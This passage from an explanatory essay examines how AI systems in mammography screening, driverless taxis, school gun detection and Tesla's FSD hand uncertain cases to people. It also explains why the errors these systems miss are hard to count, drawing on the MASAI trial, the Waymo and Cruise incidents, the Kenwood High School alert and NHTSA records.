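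The best way to find such errors is to wait for interval cancers, which patients or doctors discover between screening rounds. The Swedish MASAI trial did this after randomly assigning about 106,000 women to ordinary double reading or to a system in which software scored each examination for risk. In the software group, two radiologists read the examinations with the highest scores and one read the rest. The final results, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, showed 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. An earlier analysis found that the system reduced readings by 44 percent.

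MASAI is strong evidence that software can safely decide which examinations need a second radiologist. The trial did not test whether any examinations can safely go without a radiologist. The software also marked suspicious areas, so referral alone may not explain why there were fewer interval cancers.

Results also vary with the software and the threshold. In *Diagnostic capabilities of artificial intelligence as an additional reader*, software used for triage detected 72 percent of cancers. The review *Screening Mammography and Artificial Intelligence* cites research in which triage software correctly cleared from 17 to 91 percent of normal mammograms.

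Breast screening is unusually well suited to deferral. Each examination has the same four views, fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer, and biopsies provide reliable labels for training. A referred case can also wait for a radiologist, whereas a car moving through fog needs someone to act quickly.

### Remote help for driverless taxis

A driverless taxi has no driver to warn, so some companies let the car request help from a remote worker. When a Waymo car's software is uncertain about a situation, the car can send the worker a question and its camera views. The worker answers or suggests a route, and the car continues to drive itself.

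Many cars may need help at once, as happened when a power cut in San Francisco darkened traffic lights in December 2025. Waymo said its cars treat dark signals as four-way stops but sometimes request confirmation from a person. Waymo's cars drove through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the surge in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited in the road and added to the congestion.

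The cause was a shared fault that made many cars uncertain at the same time. Suppose 20 workers can each answer two requests a minute, and 800 cars each send one request every ten minutes. The workers then receive 80 requests a minute and answer 40, so after half an hour 1,200 are waiting. An operator that hires enough workers only for the average number of requests will have too few during a surge like this.

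A driverless car will not request help with a mistake it has not detected. In October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which also hit her. According to Cruise's recall report, the software misclassified this as a collision with the side of the taxi. Instead of staying where it was, the taxi pulled over and dragged her about 20 feet.

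### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

People can also correct an error without stopping its effects. On October 20, 2025, Omnilert software that looks for guns in school security video raised an alert about a student holding an empty crisp packet outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Omnilert said that its reviewers looked at the image and passed it to the school district's safety team.

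The safety team saw that there was no weapon and cancelled the alert. The principal, who did not realise it had been cancelled, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called for support. Police arrived with guns drawn, then handcuffed and searched the student before finding the packet.

The first reviewers repeated the software's mistake, possibly because the image resembled a gun. The second review caught the mistake, but the correction did not reach everyone who had received the alert. The district could have reduced this risk by sending the cancellation to the same people and requiring the principal to check the alert's current status before calling the police.

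### Reporting bias

Crash investigators mainly see the cases in which a warning failed. There is usually no crash to report if a car warns its driver about fog and she takes over, or if it fails to warn her but she notices the fog herself.

The nine Tesla crashes could therefore have happened with a very good detector or a useless one. Suppose glare or fog hid a hazard from the cameras 10,000 times. The detector might have warned drivers in time all but nine times, a success rate of 99.9 percent. Or it might never have warned anyone, and drivers might have noticed the hazard unaided all but nine times. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the monthly mileage driven with FSD, but that would not settle which is true without data on how much of the driving was in poor visibility.

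Owners do report correct warnings. CleanTechnica (2026) published an account by a Tesla driver who said FSD had often warned him or refused to start in bad weather. Motor1's *'The Entire Windshield is Blocked and Blinded'* describes a Cybertruck that displayed "Multiple cameras blocked or blinded" in a snowstorm, when the driver could already see that snow covered the windscreen. These reports show that the warnings sometimes work, but they provide little evidence of how often, or of how well they work in conditions that are harder to recognise than a covered camera.

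The count of crashes may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. In August 2025 the agency opened a separate audit because Tesla had filed numerous reports several months or more after the crashes (NHTSA, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025). Tesla blamed a data collection problem, which it said it had fixed (NHTSA, 2025).

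Much of the information Tesla has given NHTSA is not public. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) asks NHTSA to keep marked material secret "in perpetuity", including the company's internal analysis of how effective FSD is. It argues that competitors could use the material and that others could use it to smear the company. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports that federal records of more recent deaths are also redacted. Outside researchers may therefore be unable to calculate the rate of missed warnings even if NHTSA obtains the necessary counts.

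PRAIM avoided part of this problem. The software assessed every mammogram, including those in the control group, where radiologists could not see its results. Eisemann and colleagues could therefore count the errors it had not flagged among the cancers that radiologists found without its help. A carmaker could do something similar by recording the detector's output throughout every drive and having people review a random sample of the video. Reviewers might still miss a car hidden by glare, so some of the vehicles recording the video would also need radar or another sensor to detect it.
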